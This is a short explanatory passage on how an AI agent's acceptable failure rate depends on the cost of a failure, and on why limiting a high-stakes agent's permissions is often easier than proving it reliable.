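An agent's acceptable failure rate depends on how much a failure costs. If an owner accepts an expected loss of $1 per task, the agent can fail on 5% of tasks when a failure costs $20, 0.05% when it costs $2,000, and one in a million when it costs $1 million. Demonstrating that last rate would take about 3 million tasks without a failure, so when a failure could cost that much, it is usually easier to limit what the agent can do than to prove that it is reliable enough.
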